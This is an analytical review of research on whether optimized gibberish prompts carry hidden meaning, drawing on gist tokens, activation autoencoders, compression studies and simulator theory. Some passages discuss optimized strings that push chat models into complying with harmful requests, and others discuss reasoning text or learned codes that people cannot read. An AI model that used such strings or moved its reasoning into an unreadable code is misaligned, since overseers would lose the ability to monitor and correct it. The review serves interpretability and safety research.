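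The model's internal activity on the two prompts becomes similar only when the prediction is nearly finished. If the model first recovered the request and then worked out an answer, the similarity should increase earlier, midway through processing. At face value, this is the best internal evidence that gibberish prompts act as context that shifts predictions.

The late agreement, though, is partly due to how the researchers chose the prompts. They kept only pairs whose outputs had a divergence of at most 10, so the last layer had to make fairly similar predictions, and only the point where the convergence begins is informative.

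The chat format could be an even simpler cause of the early agreement in instruction-tuned models. Chat models usually receive prompts in a fixed format that puts the same marker after every user message. If the researchers used this format, both prompts ended in the same token, and the early layers would have had little other information at that position. Base models receive no such marker, so their two prompts would end in different tokens, and the activity there would differ from the earliest layers. The paper does not establish whether this is the reason.

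The divergence in the middle layers is harder to dismiss, but it has no baseline because Melamed and colleagues do not report the same curve for pairs of English paraphrases. Two ways of asking about star formation might also diverge in the middle layers and converge at the end, in which case the curve for evil twins would show nothing specific to gibberish.

Comparing only the last position can also miss content stored elsewhere. When a model processes "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", it may keep information about soil at the position of "soil", and attention may retrieve it only when a later layer uses it. The two prompts could then share content throughout the network even though their last positions look quite different. Comparing all positions would be better, but it is difficult because the tokens of a twin don't line up with those of the original.

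### Strings made from a known text

Internal measurements by Duan and colleagues seem to support the view that gibberish prompts are messages in a hidden language. The garbled strings they used contain most of the original words, so the model has far more ordinary language to recover than in most AutoPrompt strings.

The researchers deleted tokens one at a time from the garbled maths problems and measured how far the final vector at the last position moved in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Deleting a token from the original problem usually moved the vector more than deleting a token of added noise. This suggests that the model relies mostly on the ordinary words, as the noisy-language reading predicts, but it does not show that the model works out how those words fit together.

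Duan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the question to infer the right arrangement of the garbled words. They base this on the finding that the model's vectors for the garbled text and the original became more alike as it processed the question, and they show three examples.

But these models process text from left to right, so a later question cannot change the vectors for the garbled words before it. The vectors that become more alike must include those for the question itself, which is identical in both versions. Adding "How many geckos did Brandon sell?" to two unrelated texts would probably also make their vectors somewhat more alike. Without that comparison as a control, nobody can tell how much of the change comes from shared content in the text before the question.

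Duan and colleagues also mapped the activity of middle layers onto the output vocabulary to see whether the words appeared in a better order. They give two examples, with the noise removed from the garbled text.

In the first original, Brandon sold 86 geckos last year, and the text continues, "He sold twice that many the year before." The garbled keywords are "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He", and the researchers read "brandon He sold he 86 sold twice sold twice sold last twice year sold" from the middle layers. The second original is "Ruiz receives a monthly salary of $500." Its garbled keywords are "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", and the researchers read "a monthly $500 a salary a Ruiz a receives a receives a salary" from the middle layers.

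Some words are reordered. "He sold" and "sold twice" occur in the original but not in the list of garbled keywords, and "receives a salary" is closer to the original sentence. The number 86 also appears, though it is not in the keyword list. It may have been in the full garbled string and been lost when the researchers removed the noise.

However, this method is designed to show predictions of the next word. After "Brandon" and "He", a model might predict "sold" simply because the verb has already appeared and often follows a person. Such predictions may be part of how models make sense of scrambled text, but a model can make them without having formed a complete statement. The reading for Brandon does not include "geckos" or make clear which year's sales were twice as large.

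In another test, they trained a probe to predict the grammatical structure of ordinary English sentences from Llama 3 8B's activations, then applied it to the garbled version of "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative". They read one part of the resulting tree as "EcoGardens proceeded initiative that launched one sustainable pack." This connects the right words, but the initiative does the launching instead of EcoGardens. A probe of this kind will produce a tree for any string, and this is a single example with a hand-picked part.

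So the conflict with Kervadec and colleagues is smaller than it seems. Garbled text that keeps most of the original words can produce internal states related to those the original produces, while strings with few of those words may affect the model through other mechanisms. Both cases are compatible with the noisy-language reading, as long as it isn't taken to explain every optimized prompt.

### Translating activations into text

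Most of these methods show how similar two states are but not what they contain. Newer tools are meant to describe activations in plain English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only that description and produces an estimate of the vector. Training rewards descriptions that lead to estimates close to the original.

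To score the result, they compare the reconstruction's error with the error of always guessing the average vector:

$$\text{fraction explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here *h* is the original vector, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

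Nobody seems to have published a test of such tools on optimized prompts. A test would be feasible because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released versions for open models. A researcher could run the verbalizer at each position of an evil twin and check whether the descriptions include the request or only its keywords. For the soil prompt, "a request for two methods" would be a more interesting description than "gardening".

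Such a result would need careful checking because the verbalizers often produce made-up details. In the Claude versions' descriptions of ordinary text, claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. Details like "two", which would distinguish a request from a topic, are therefore the ones the tool gets wrong most often.

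Gibberish could make this worse because the Claude verbalizers learned mostly from activations for ordinary text. They might describe a strange activation as if it were the most similar ordinary one. The reconstruction score is a partial check. If it were much lower for gibberish than for English, the descriptions of gibberish activations would be leaving a lot out.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a verbalizer can do more than guess the nearby text and rewrite it. If that were all it did, "aerate soil" in the description would add nothing to "aerate soil" in the prompt. In the study, three models that had each been trained to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it received the same prompts. None of the prompts contained the secret words, but the verbalizer gave a different answer for each model, so it must have used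 information from the activations that was not in the text.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise the more basic objection that a description can be wrong about what an activation does even when a good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. They prefer tests that change an internal state and observe the effect. In their example, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

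The same approach could test whether "két" works as a number. Researchers could copy the activations at "két" into the position of "three" while the model processes "Name three ways to save money." If the model listed two ways, the gibberish would have supplied a number the model can use in another request. As a control, researchers could copy activations from one of the filler tokens instead.

Natural language autoencoders can also be used for this kind of editing. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the verbalizer's description mentioned the word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The edit succeeded about half the time, so the descriptions capture something that affects the output, though imperfectly.

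The original tool describes one layer and one position at a time, which is a drawback if a prompt's content is spread over several tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended it to several layers and positions and reduced its false claims. They also found that all their test scores improved early in training, but longer training could lower scores on some auditing tests.

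These autoencoders have also produced unreadable text that carries information. The verbalizer normally starts from examples of clear English summaries. In some early runs without those examples, its descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving, so the reconstructor must have been getting usable information from the garbled text. Prompt search leaves the model's weights frozen, but this training adjusted the verbalizer and the reconstructor together, so a private code could develop between them.

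## Comparison cases: strings built to carry content and strings unrelated to the task

Researchers don't know in advance whether an evil twin contains a request. They can compare this kind of optimized prompt with strings or vectors built to carry a particular text, and with prompts unrelated to the task, because they already know what those contain.

### A code that the model learns to read

Gist tokens are probably the clearest example of a private code in a language model. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) trained LLaMA-7B and FLAN-T5-XXL to compress an instruction such as "Translate this to French" into one extra token. They put this gist token between the instruction and the text to be translated, and prevented everything after the token from attending to anything before it. The model could then follow the instruction only if it had stored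 the instruction in the gist token's activations. Nobody could type such a token into another model, because its content is the activations that this model computes in each layer.

Instructions written by people had about 26 tokens on average, so a single gist token shortens them by a factor of 26. ChatGPT compared the answers with those of a model that had read the full instruction. A win rate of 50% would mean that the answers were equally good. These are the results for LLaMA-7B:

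| What the model received | Familiar instructions, new inputs | New instructions | New instructions written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gist token | 48.6% | 49.7% | 45.8% |
| One keyword | 34.5% | 29.3% | 24.6% |
| No instruction | 31.5% | 25.4% | 22.2% |

The gist token preserved most of the benefit of the instruction, even for instructions that were not in the training data. On a sample of 100 human-written instructions, human judges gave win rates of 52% for LLaMA-7B and 41% for FLAN-T5-XXL. Using two, five or ten gist tokens made little difference.

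The keyword row bears on the noisy-language reading. Mu and colleagues made each keyword by taking the first token of the most distinctive word in an instruction, so "Write a letter to your boss asking for an increase in salary" became "salary". Although the model was trained on such keywords, they worked barely better than no instruction. A topic word therefore conveys little of a request. But the comparison doesn't show that keywords contribute little to evil twins. Evil twins usually contain several ordinary words, and one token can hold far less than the activations at a gist token.

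Training made this code possible because the same model learned both to write the gist and to read it, so both sides could adapt, as in the signalling games that Skyrms describes. Prompt search doesn't include this training. The gist's content can also be put back into words, at least partly. According to *Say More with Less* (2024), an ordinary model's decoder, the part that writes text, can turn learned gist vectors into short written prompts that improve the answers of two Llama models.

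### A whole chapter in one vector

A model can also reproduce a text from a vector it wasn't trained to decode. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) kept the model's weights frozen and put one adjustable vector in front of a text. They optimized the vector separately for each text, for up to 5,000 steps, to make the text as probable as possible. With one such vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce book passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy.

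The model did equally well on fan fiction published after its training, and it could reproduce 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, so familiarity with the books does not explain its success with them. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by roughly the same amount in each case, about 4,900 bits for the books and 4,500 for the random words. The vector must therefore have stored most of the random text.

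The ratio of 1,568 to 1 compares tokens with a vector, though, and a vector is much bigger than a token. This vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, while choosing one token from Llama 3's vocabulary takes about 17 bits. The vector takes up more space on disk than the text, so the result provides little evidence about how much ten typed tokens could hold.

The accuracy figure also depends on how the model is tested. Kuratov and colleagues gave the model the correct preceding text for each prediction. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the model continue from its own output instead. For 1,568-token texts, accuracy fell from 99.96% to 40% on average, because a mistake in the first or second token derailed everything after it. They then lengthened the text one token at a time, adding the next token only once the model could write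 all of the text so far without help. With this method, the model reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens perfectly, so the high capacity does not depend on supplying the correct text.

It is less clear that the model can do anything with the stored text except recite it. Tarasov and colleagues tested this with HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage from four options. They made a vector for each passage and put it in front of the passage. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, even though the model could still read the passage. On a test that required written answers, the model produced almost no valid ones with these vectors, while a random vector did little harm.

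The drop in HellaSwag accuracy came from attention to the vector in the first several layers. When the researchers blocked that attention, accuracy recovered, but the model could no longer recite the passage. They conclude that a vector can produce perfect recitation through brittle steering, without giving the model a representation it can use for other purposes.

That conclusion goes slightly further than the HellaSwag test supports, because a vector that pushes a model to recite something will interfere with other tasks whether or not the model can use the content in them. Asking the model questions about the passage, with the passage removed, would be a more direct test. Still, the result is a reason for caution about optimized prompts that force one exact sentence, because even perfect reproduction of a text is no evidence that the model can use what the text says.

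A vector can hold a long text without belonging to a vocabulary in which similar vectors mean similar things. When Kuratov and colleagues optimized several vectors for the same text from different starting points, the results were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Points on the line between two successful vectors also failed to reproduce the text perfectly.

### Shortened prompts and shorthand

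Shortened prompts remain ordinary text. LLMLingua, a compression method from 2023, shortens a prompt coarsely at first and then token by token. The compression is separate from the model that reads the result, so that model needs no special training. Kuratov and colleagues cite compression of up to 20 times with a negligible loss in performance. Performance here means how well the model does its task, so a negligible loss does not mean a reader could reconstruct the original wording. Later versions extend the method to long documents.

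These prompts fit the noisy-language reading, except that they have no padding. All their content is in words and fragments that already had a meaning, and the reader fills the gaps. Long prompts can be shortened by a factor of 20 because they contain a great deal that the task doesn't need. A short prompt such as "Name two ways to aerate soil." would lose its meaning if it were cut by anything close to that much.

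Models can also write such shorthand. The shorthand that Zhu and colleagues tested came from prompting alone, and it was hard for students to read but not for Gemini. Prompting can only bring out an ability that the model already has, as Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. A model trained on telegrams, lecture notes and program code has processed plenty of abbreviated text, so its success with shorthand can be explained without a language of its own.

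Odd wording is not always compressed. Sullivan and Koller give an example of the style that users call "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." The plain English version, "Only owners can merge", is shorter.

Artificial agents can develop their own code if training rewards them for communicating. Sullivan and Koller describe a 2018 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel in which small networks, trained from scratch to reach goals together, invented a code from abstract symbols. The code was compositional, meaning that the agents combined symbols to express new things. It fully qualifies as a private code, and it arose because senders and receivers learned together.

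### Short strings that retrieve long texts

A short prompt can produce a long text that it doesn't contain, if the model already knows the text. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned this into a test of memorization. They look for the shortest prompt that makes a model write a given text exactly, and calculate the adversarial compression ratio:

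$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{number of tokens in the text}}{\text{number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it}}$$

A text counts as memorized if the ratio is above 1. The search starts with five random tokens and improves them with GCG. If the prompt works, the search repeats with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. GCG can miss a shorter prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the one it finds.

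In one example, Llama-2-7B-chat received "Give me a famous quote." followed by two optimized tokens, "Iron imper". It responded with a 16-word quotation that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". Suppose the quotation is 24 tokens long and the instruction is six. The ratio of output tokens to input tokens is then 24/2, or 12, if only the optimized tokens count as input, and 24/8, or 3, if the instruction counts too.

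The prompt is too short to contain the quotation. Two tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary carry at most 30 bits, and 24 tokens of fluent text need about 140, so most of the wording must come from the model's weights. The prompt only has to identify which text to produce, and it does so in a fairly readable way. The instruction is to give a famous quotation, and "imper" begins the quotation's first word. Another optimized prompt, for a line by Dumbledore about choices and abilities, contains "Harry Potter", "quoted" and "brave theme".

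To check the method, Schwarzschild and colleagues applied it to several kinds of text on Pythia-1.4B:

| Text | Average ratio | Texts with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotations | 1.17 | 47% |
| The same quotations, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 0.68 | 11% |
| News sentences published after the model's training | – | None |
| Random tokens | – | None |

The paraphrases express much the same ideas as the quotations but are much harder to compress. Short prompts therefore retrieve specific wording the model has stored, rather than express an idea that the model then puts into words.

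The news sentences provide some of the best evidence against a dense private code. A perfectly efficient code could express a fluent sentence in fewer than half as many tokens. If models could interpret such a code and GCG could find prompts in it, short prompts should have worked for new sentences as well as for famous ones. For the news sentences, GCG never found a prompt shorter than the sentence itself. It could have missed some, but a second search method that doesn't use gradients produced a similar pattern. The failure with random tokens is less informative, since there are far too few short prompts to cover all the longer strings.

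### Prompts with nothing relevant to decode

Some prompts, at the other extreme, affect a model although they have nothing to do with its task. Webson and Pavlick showed in 2022 that models could perform well with irrelevant or even misleading instructions. Khashabi and colleagues found that learned vectors could also work well when the words closest to them were unrelated to the task.

*Spurious Prompts* describes a search for irrelevant instructions. The language model Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24 system prompts based on things like tone, ritual or an invented character. It was instructed not to mention the task or give advice on solving it, and a filter removed any prompt that contained a forbidden word. For mathematics, the forbidden words included "number", "equation" and "calculate". The researchers kept the five prompts that led to the most correct answers, had Qwen write 24 variations, and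 repeated this for three rounds. They then tested the best prompt on new questions.

On the largest model tested, also Qwen3.5-27B, these prompts averaged 73% accuracy across seven benchmarks. The best general-purpose prompting method reached 60%, and PromptWizard, a program that writes prompts for a specific task, reached 68%. But on Llama-3.2-1B, the irrelevant prompts scored 37.7%, just below the best standard method at 37.9%.

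It is hard to tell how much the irrelevant part contributed, because the main comparison does not include an empty system prompt, and the prompts also had to tell the model to answer the user's question directly. Some of the standard methods may have lowered the large model's score. With one of them, it scored only 47% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 92% with an irrelevant prompt.

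Results from moving prompts between tasks suggest that the prompts contain relevant information about the form of the answer. With a prompt found for GSM8K, OLMo-3-7B answered 90% of the GSM8K problems correctly. A prompt found on the same model for medical multiple-choice questions reduced its GSM8K accuracy to 14%, and reduced the accuracy of two smaller models to 2% or less. The most likely reason is that the medical prompt made the models answer with a letter when the maths problems needed a number.

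The paper reports that the prompts also transfer poorly between models, but its results are less clear on this. Llama-3.2-1B scored 36.5% on GSM8K with the prompt found for OLMo and 38.7% with its own, so its low score with OLMo's prompt is mostly due to the model being weak. Qwen3.5-0.8B lost much more, scoring 38% with OLMo's prompt and 53% with its own.

The researchers also used the search to steer models towards unusual behaviour, and tried prompts made mostly of gibberish. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each:

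| Behaviour | Plain instruction | Unrelated prompt in English | Mostly gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 41% (best standard method) | 54% | 55% |
| Answers incorrectly | 71% | 72% | 63% |
| Chooses option A | 92% | 99.7% | 57% |

Gibberish worked as well as English for getting correct answers. This is a good example of the conditioning reading, because the gibberish has no content about science for the model to recover. The bit of English that sets the answer format may account for much of the effect.

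For option A, the English prompts did much better, but they work more like hints than irrelevant text. The researchers had told the generator to build them around primacy, the idea of being first, and a model can connect that theme to the first option. The paper treats the 57% for gibberish as a failure, although it is well above the 25% expected if the right answers were spread evenly over the options.

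Irrelevant prompts failed when the target was more specific. The researchers looked for prompts that would make the models answer GSM8K problems with prime numbers. A plain instruction got prime numbers from Qwen3.5-27B 66% of the time, while the irrelevant prompt got them 15% of the time. On the other three models, the irrelevant prompts also got them 14% to 15% of the time. The similar rates suggest that the models may give prime numbers this often without the prompts, in which case the prompts had no effect. Irrelevant context can evidently make a model more careful or change the form of its answers, but there is little sign that it can specify what the answer should be.

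### Reasoning text that people cannot read

Models that reason before they answer sometimes write text that people can hardly follow. The evaluation group METR found passages such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. Unlike in prompt search, the same model writes and reads this text, and training can adjust both abilities together.

Sullivan and Koller explain how training could lead to this. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if the answer is correct, whether or not the reasoning is readable. They measure a model's drift from human language with KL divergence, and prove that this training puts no limit on the drift. Training on worked solutions does limit it, because the model has to keep imitating its examples.

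The proof shows that unreadable reasoning is possible, but not that it carries content. It uses a hypothetical model that writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write and then gives the most probable correct answer. This model's answer doesn't depend on its reasoning, so the theorem is equally compatible with a private code and with meaningless filler.

Their experiments come closer to testing content. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, some with rewards and some with worked solutions. Then they replaced a model's reasoning about one problem with its reasoning about another and measured how far the probability of its original answer fell. It fell by 0.69 in one Llama run trained with rewards and by 0.34 in one Gemma run, and the drop was significant in every run. The models therefore do rely on what the reasoning contains. However, arithmetic reasoning usually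 includes the final number or the last step before it, so swapping it would change the answer even if the odd phrases around the numbers meant nothing.

In another test, other models had to guess the answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the problem. For Llama and Gemma, Sullivan and Koller found reasoning trained with rewards harder to follow than reasoning trained on worked solutions, and this remained true when they compared versions with similar accuracy. Even copies of the same model, trained with the same rewards but a different random seed, had more trouble with each other's reasoning. Qwen showed no such effect. It could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering.

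Private codes would look roughly like this, with each training run developing its own. But the copies trained on worked solutions had all learned to imitate the same human style, which would make them easier for one another to predict even without private codes. The text was also only mildly strange. In one example, the model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their models, which had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, never produced anything as illegible as the passages from GPT-5.

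Reasoning text can also help a model even when it lacks the content it seems to have. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on problems with step-by-step solutions. Some of the models learned from corrupted steps unrelated to the problem being solved. They performed about as well as models trained on correct steps, and generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of problems. A reader who saw the steps followed by a correct answer would naturally assume that the steps had led to it. Readers can easily make the same mistake with an optimized prompt that happens to include a few suitable words.

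### Where optimized prompts fit

Evil twins are most like shortened prompts in how well they transfer between models. Many twins found on Vicuna also worked on Gemini Pro and GPT-4. Gist tokens and crammed vectors cannot do this, because they consist of numbers that fit one model. Evil twins are also much more specific than irrelevant prompts. The twin for the soil request gets answers about aerating soil, whereas an irrelevant prompt could not get a model to prefer prime numbers.

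Strings that force a single sentence have more in common with crammed vectors and the prompts that retrieve quotations. Most of these strings stop working after one small change, and they work mainly for text the model was already fairly likely to write. They count as successful if the model reproduces the text exactly, which crammed vectors also achieve even though they disrupt the model's other abilities.

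The strings that Duan and colleagues made for question answering score close to shortened prompts on the most demanding measure, whether a model can use the content for a new task. This is not surprising, because the strings contain nearly all the original words. No one has run the same test on evil twins.

The filler in an evil twin may still work like an irrelevant prompt. Gibberish can change the form of a model's answers, and the KL divergence between two prompts depends heavily on form, as the large effect of replacing "of sharing" with "to share" showed. The search could therefore lower the divergence by using ordinary words to set the answer's subject and odd tokens to adjust its style and opening. The noisy-language reading would then be right about some of the string's tokens and the conditioning reading about the rest.

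## What each reading implies for simulator theories of language models

Leftover words and odd tokens both work by changing what a model predicts. Simulator theory is a stronger claim about how prompts do this. On this view, a base model uses the text so far as evidence about what produced it, such as a person asking a question or a program writing a log, and continues as that source probably would.

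The theory takes its name from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus that compares a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a person taking a test, but we attribute a wrong answer to the person, not to physics. Similarly, janus distinguishes the model (the simulator) from the characters and events in its text (the "simulacra"), so a character can have goals even if the model has none.

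On this view, instructions have no special status. They work because text that complies with them often comes next, and they can fail when other text is more likely.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) entered "Please write me a poem about cats" into Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, without the usual chat formatting. The model continued the text instead of writing a poem. It closed a quotation and added the settings of a Jupyter notebook, a type of file that programmers use, as if the request were text stored in one.

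A prompt usually fits many sources. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare this to 20 questions. A chatbot that claims to be thinking of an object has not chosen one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and may name a different object if the player regenerates the final answer. In the same way, each new word narrows the range of authors or characters that fit the text, without the model settling on one. Shanahan and colleagues offer this as a way to describe behaviour, and leave open whether the model represents the possibilities internally.

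Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make a stronger claim in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They compare the training text to camera footage of the world. In their account, the model treats a prompt as a piece of footage, infers which states of the world most likely produced it, and predicts what the camera would show next. The inference step, which they call back inference, depends on which sources are common. The record of an exceptionally strong chess game would have pointed to human grandmasters in 1990 but to a computer in 2022.

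### Why gibberish is a problem for the theory

Strings like "Produ bundcules" occur in corrupted files, failed scans and spam, where more gibberish usually follows. Hardly any documents follow such a string with a clear paragraph about stars. An ideal predictor, one whose probabilities match those of the training text, should therefore predict more gibberish.

Keywords in a garbled string could make a damaged question a more probable source than meaningless debris. Suppose an ideal predictor considers only two sources, a damaged question about stars and debris, and the odds of question to debris are 1 to 1,000 before it takes the keywords into account. If the keywords are 5,000 times as likely to appear in the damaged question as in the debris, multiplying the initial odds by 5,000 gives 5 to 1 in favour of the question, or a probability of about 83%.

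Even then, an answer is not certain. If clear answers follow only 30% of damaged questions, because the rest appear in lists of search queries or on forums where nobody replied, the probability of an answer is about 25%.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the keywords favour the question by only 50 to 1, its probability falls to about 5%. It therefore matters whether real optimized prompts contain enough evidence, and there are two reasons to doubt that they do.

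One is that keywords identify a topic better than they identify a request. The word "stars" also fits a broken caption or a list of tags from an astronomy page. Suppose that 2 of the 1,000 parts of debris come from such pages, and that the keywords fit them as well as they fit the question:

| Possible source | Starting weight | Relative fit of the keywords | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
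| Damaged question about stars | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 31% |
| Debris from a page about stars | 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 63% |
| Other debris | 998 | 1 | 998 | 6% |

The predictor now assigns high probability to the topic, but it still predicts more junk text. The string needs words typical of requests to make a request its most likely source. The twin for the soil prompt has "két" and "ways" as well as "aerate soil". The twin for the star prompt has "of stars" and perhaps traces of "produce" and "effect", but no clear request for an explanation.

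The other reason is the filler. People who damage a question by accident usually leave most of it intact, so a fragment like "bundcules" is evidence of debris. If a string contains five such fragments, each three times as likely in debris as in a damaged question, together they reduce the odds that the string is a damaged question by a factor of 243. In the original example with two sources, the probability of the question falls from 83% to 2%.

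Nobody seems to have measured these ratios for real optimized prompts. Researchers could estimate them with a language model by comparing the probability of a string after an introduction such as "Badly scanned exam questions on astronomy:" with its probability after "Contents of a corrupted file:". This would show only what the model has learned about such text, but that is what matters for its predictions.

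Some strings in earlier experiments contain good evidence about the kind of document, such as "wiki". But deleting "Tom" had little effect in the children's-story model, which shows that a string can contain a good clue that contributes little to the string's effect.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest another possible source. If a prompt is improbable enough as a real document, the model may treat it as text written to prompt a model. The web now contains papers that print optimized strings next to the outputs they produced, so a recent model could have learned to predict a clear answer after gibberish. Such papers cannot explain results on Pythia, because its training data, the Pile, dates from 2020 and GCG from 2023. This explanation also doesn't account for what the answer is about, so the string would still need to identify the subject.

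### If the strings are in a private code

A private code would be the most damaging result for simulator theory, which explains a prompt's effect by what followed similar text in training. Nobody has written in the supposed code, so the training text could not have taught the model what "bundcules" stands for. If a model still decoded such words reliably and used them in new tasks, it would contain an interpreter that the theory does not describe.

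The web contains codes that people use, such as Morse code and simple ciphers, and puzzles with their solutions. A model that decodes these could be imitating the people and programs that do so, even if the particular message was not in its training data.

Marks and colleagues discuss a popular image of a language model as a shoggoth, an alien creature that has its own goals and wears a friendly assistant as a mask. Evidence that a model interprets a private code would show that simulator theory is incomplete, but it would not show that the shoggoth image is right, because decoding a string does not require goals.

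After a model has learned to predict text, further training could also produce a code, for example in the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their version of the theory predicts anything about this. The reasoning should stay readable if the model treats it as the assistant's thoughts, but it doesn't have to if the model treats it as a tool for working out what the assistant would do.

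### If the strings are noisy language

The noisy-language reading fits simulator theory much better. *Simulators* includes Google queries and internet comments among the writing that models learn to imitate, and the web is also full of typos, bad scans and clumsy translations. Damaged text often appears next to clear text. A forum question full of mistakes may get a careful reply, and a web page may show an ungrammatical search query such as "aerate soil two ways" above fluent results.

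A model that has learned these patterns can reasonably predict a clear answer after a garbled request. Inferring a specific enough source would amount to recovering the request, as with the hidden concepts of Xie and colleagues.

However, optimized prompts do not look much like damaged human text. Typing errors usually leave words in order and most letters in place, and scanners confuse similar shapes, such as "rn" and "m". Neither kind of error would turn an English request into a mixture of Hungarian, Romanian and code. Search queries look more like these prompts, but they seldom contain so much filler.

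Researchers could test whether a model treats an optimized prompt as a damaged request by keeping the prompt's ordinary words and replacing the filler with realistic typing errors. If the model does treat it that way, the change should make an answer more likely, because the new prompt looks more like a damaged request. If only the original filler works, the prompt's effect must depend on something besides its resemblance to damaged human writing.

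The model's output can also show what kind of source it has inferred. Llama 2 described its headline as the result of computer code, so it had apparently treated the string as code, which is a plausible source for a jumble of symbols and words. Simulator theory predicts this sort of continuation, but the theory that the string means "write this headline" does not.

### If the strings work by accident

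A string that works by accident is still consistent with the claim that prompts are conditions, but that claim is weak because it holds for any program whose output depends on its input. For example, a program that prints a soup recipe whenever its input has exactly 37 characters has a conditional distribution, but it doesn't infer anything about who wrote the input.

Simulator theory needs the model's probabilities to be close to those of the training text, at least for the prompts it covers. Let *p* stand for the probabilities in the training text and *q* for the model's. Training minimizes the average loss

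$$\mathbb{E}_{(\text{prompt},\,\text{next})\sim p}\big[-\log q(\text{next}\mid \text{prompt})\big]$$

where the average runs over beginnings of training documents and the tokens that follow them. A prompt that never occurs there adds nothing to the average. Two models could therefore have exactly the same loss and still continue "Produ bundcules" differently, one with debris and the other with an account of star formation. Learning to predict real documents may teach a model habits that carry over sensibly to strange strings, but the loss does not guarantee it.

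Such an accident would be consistent with the mathematics of conditioning but would conflict with the claim that the model infers a plausible source, because the model would write about stars even though nothing in the string makes a text about stars a likely continuation. The units that Kervadec and colleagues found may be an example, since it is hard to think of a source that would connect programming terms with naming continents.

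Hubinger and colleagues hope to get useful work from powerful models by choosing prompts that imply a human author, and they worry about prompts that imply a dangerous AI. This plan relies on people being able to tell what a prompt implies. If a gibberish string affects the model by accident, people can't use the string's apparent source to predict what the model will write.

### Is the theory too easy to save?

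Defenders can reply that simulator theory covers only familiar text. Marks and colleagues make a version of this argument about optimized strings that get chat models to comply with harmful requests. They doubt that the model predicts an assistant will be more obliging towards people who write gibberish. They think the strings exploit "bugs" in the model, which still simulates the assistant, but badly, as a drunk author might write a character. Once the model's response opens with agreement, the model infers that the assistant is complying and continues accordingly.

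The part about the opening is fairly easy to test. Researchers could have the model write the first few words of its answer to an evil twin, delete the twin, and have the model continue from those words alone. If the rest of the answer stays much the same, the string only had to produce the opening. If the answer loses a requested detail that the opening did not mention, the string was still affecting the answer after the opening.

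The part about bugs is harder to test, because defenders could call any awkward result a bug. Marks and colleagues discuss a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may be using the digits to send readers a coded message. Only the last would count against their theory. They attribute most of AI assistants' strange mistakes to the first two explanations, so few mistakes could count as evidence against it.

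Defenders can also choose convenient assumptions about which sources are common. For example, models trained to write insecure code sometimes begin to produce statements about wanting to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by treating insecure code as evidence of a malicious author. But careless programmers far outnumber malicious ones, so if the models had stayed harmless, a defender could have explained that too.

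Still, the theory can make predictions that could turn out to be false when its supporters specify what should change and in which direction. For example, if malicious authors are more likely than others to write insecure code, training a model on such code should make malice more likely than before, however rare it was at the start. The effect should disappear if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since the code is then no longer evidence of bad intentions. Marks and colleagues report that such prompts do prevent the broader change.

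Supporters of the theory had reasons unrelated to gibberish for restricting it to familiar text. In 2022, janus noted that many different rules could fit the training text equally well and disagree elsewhere. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that if people know only that a model was trained on prediction, it could behave arbitrarily outside its training distribution.

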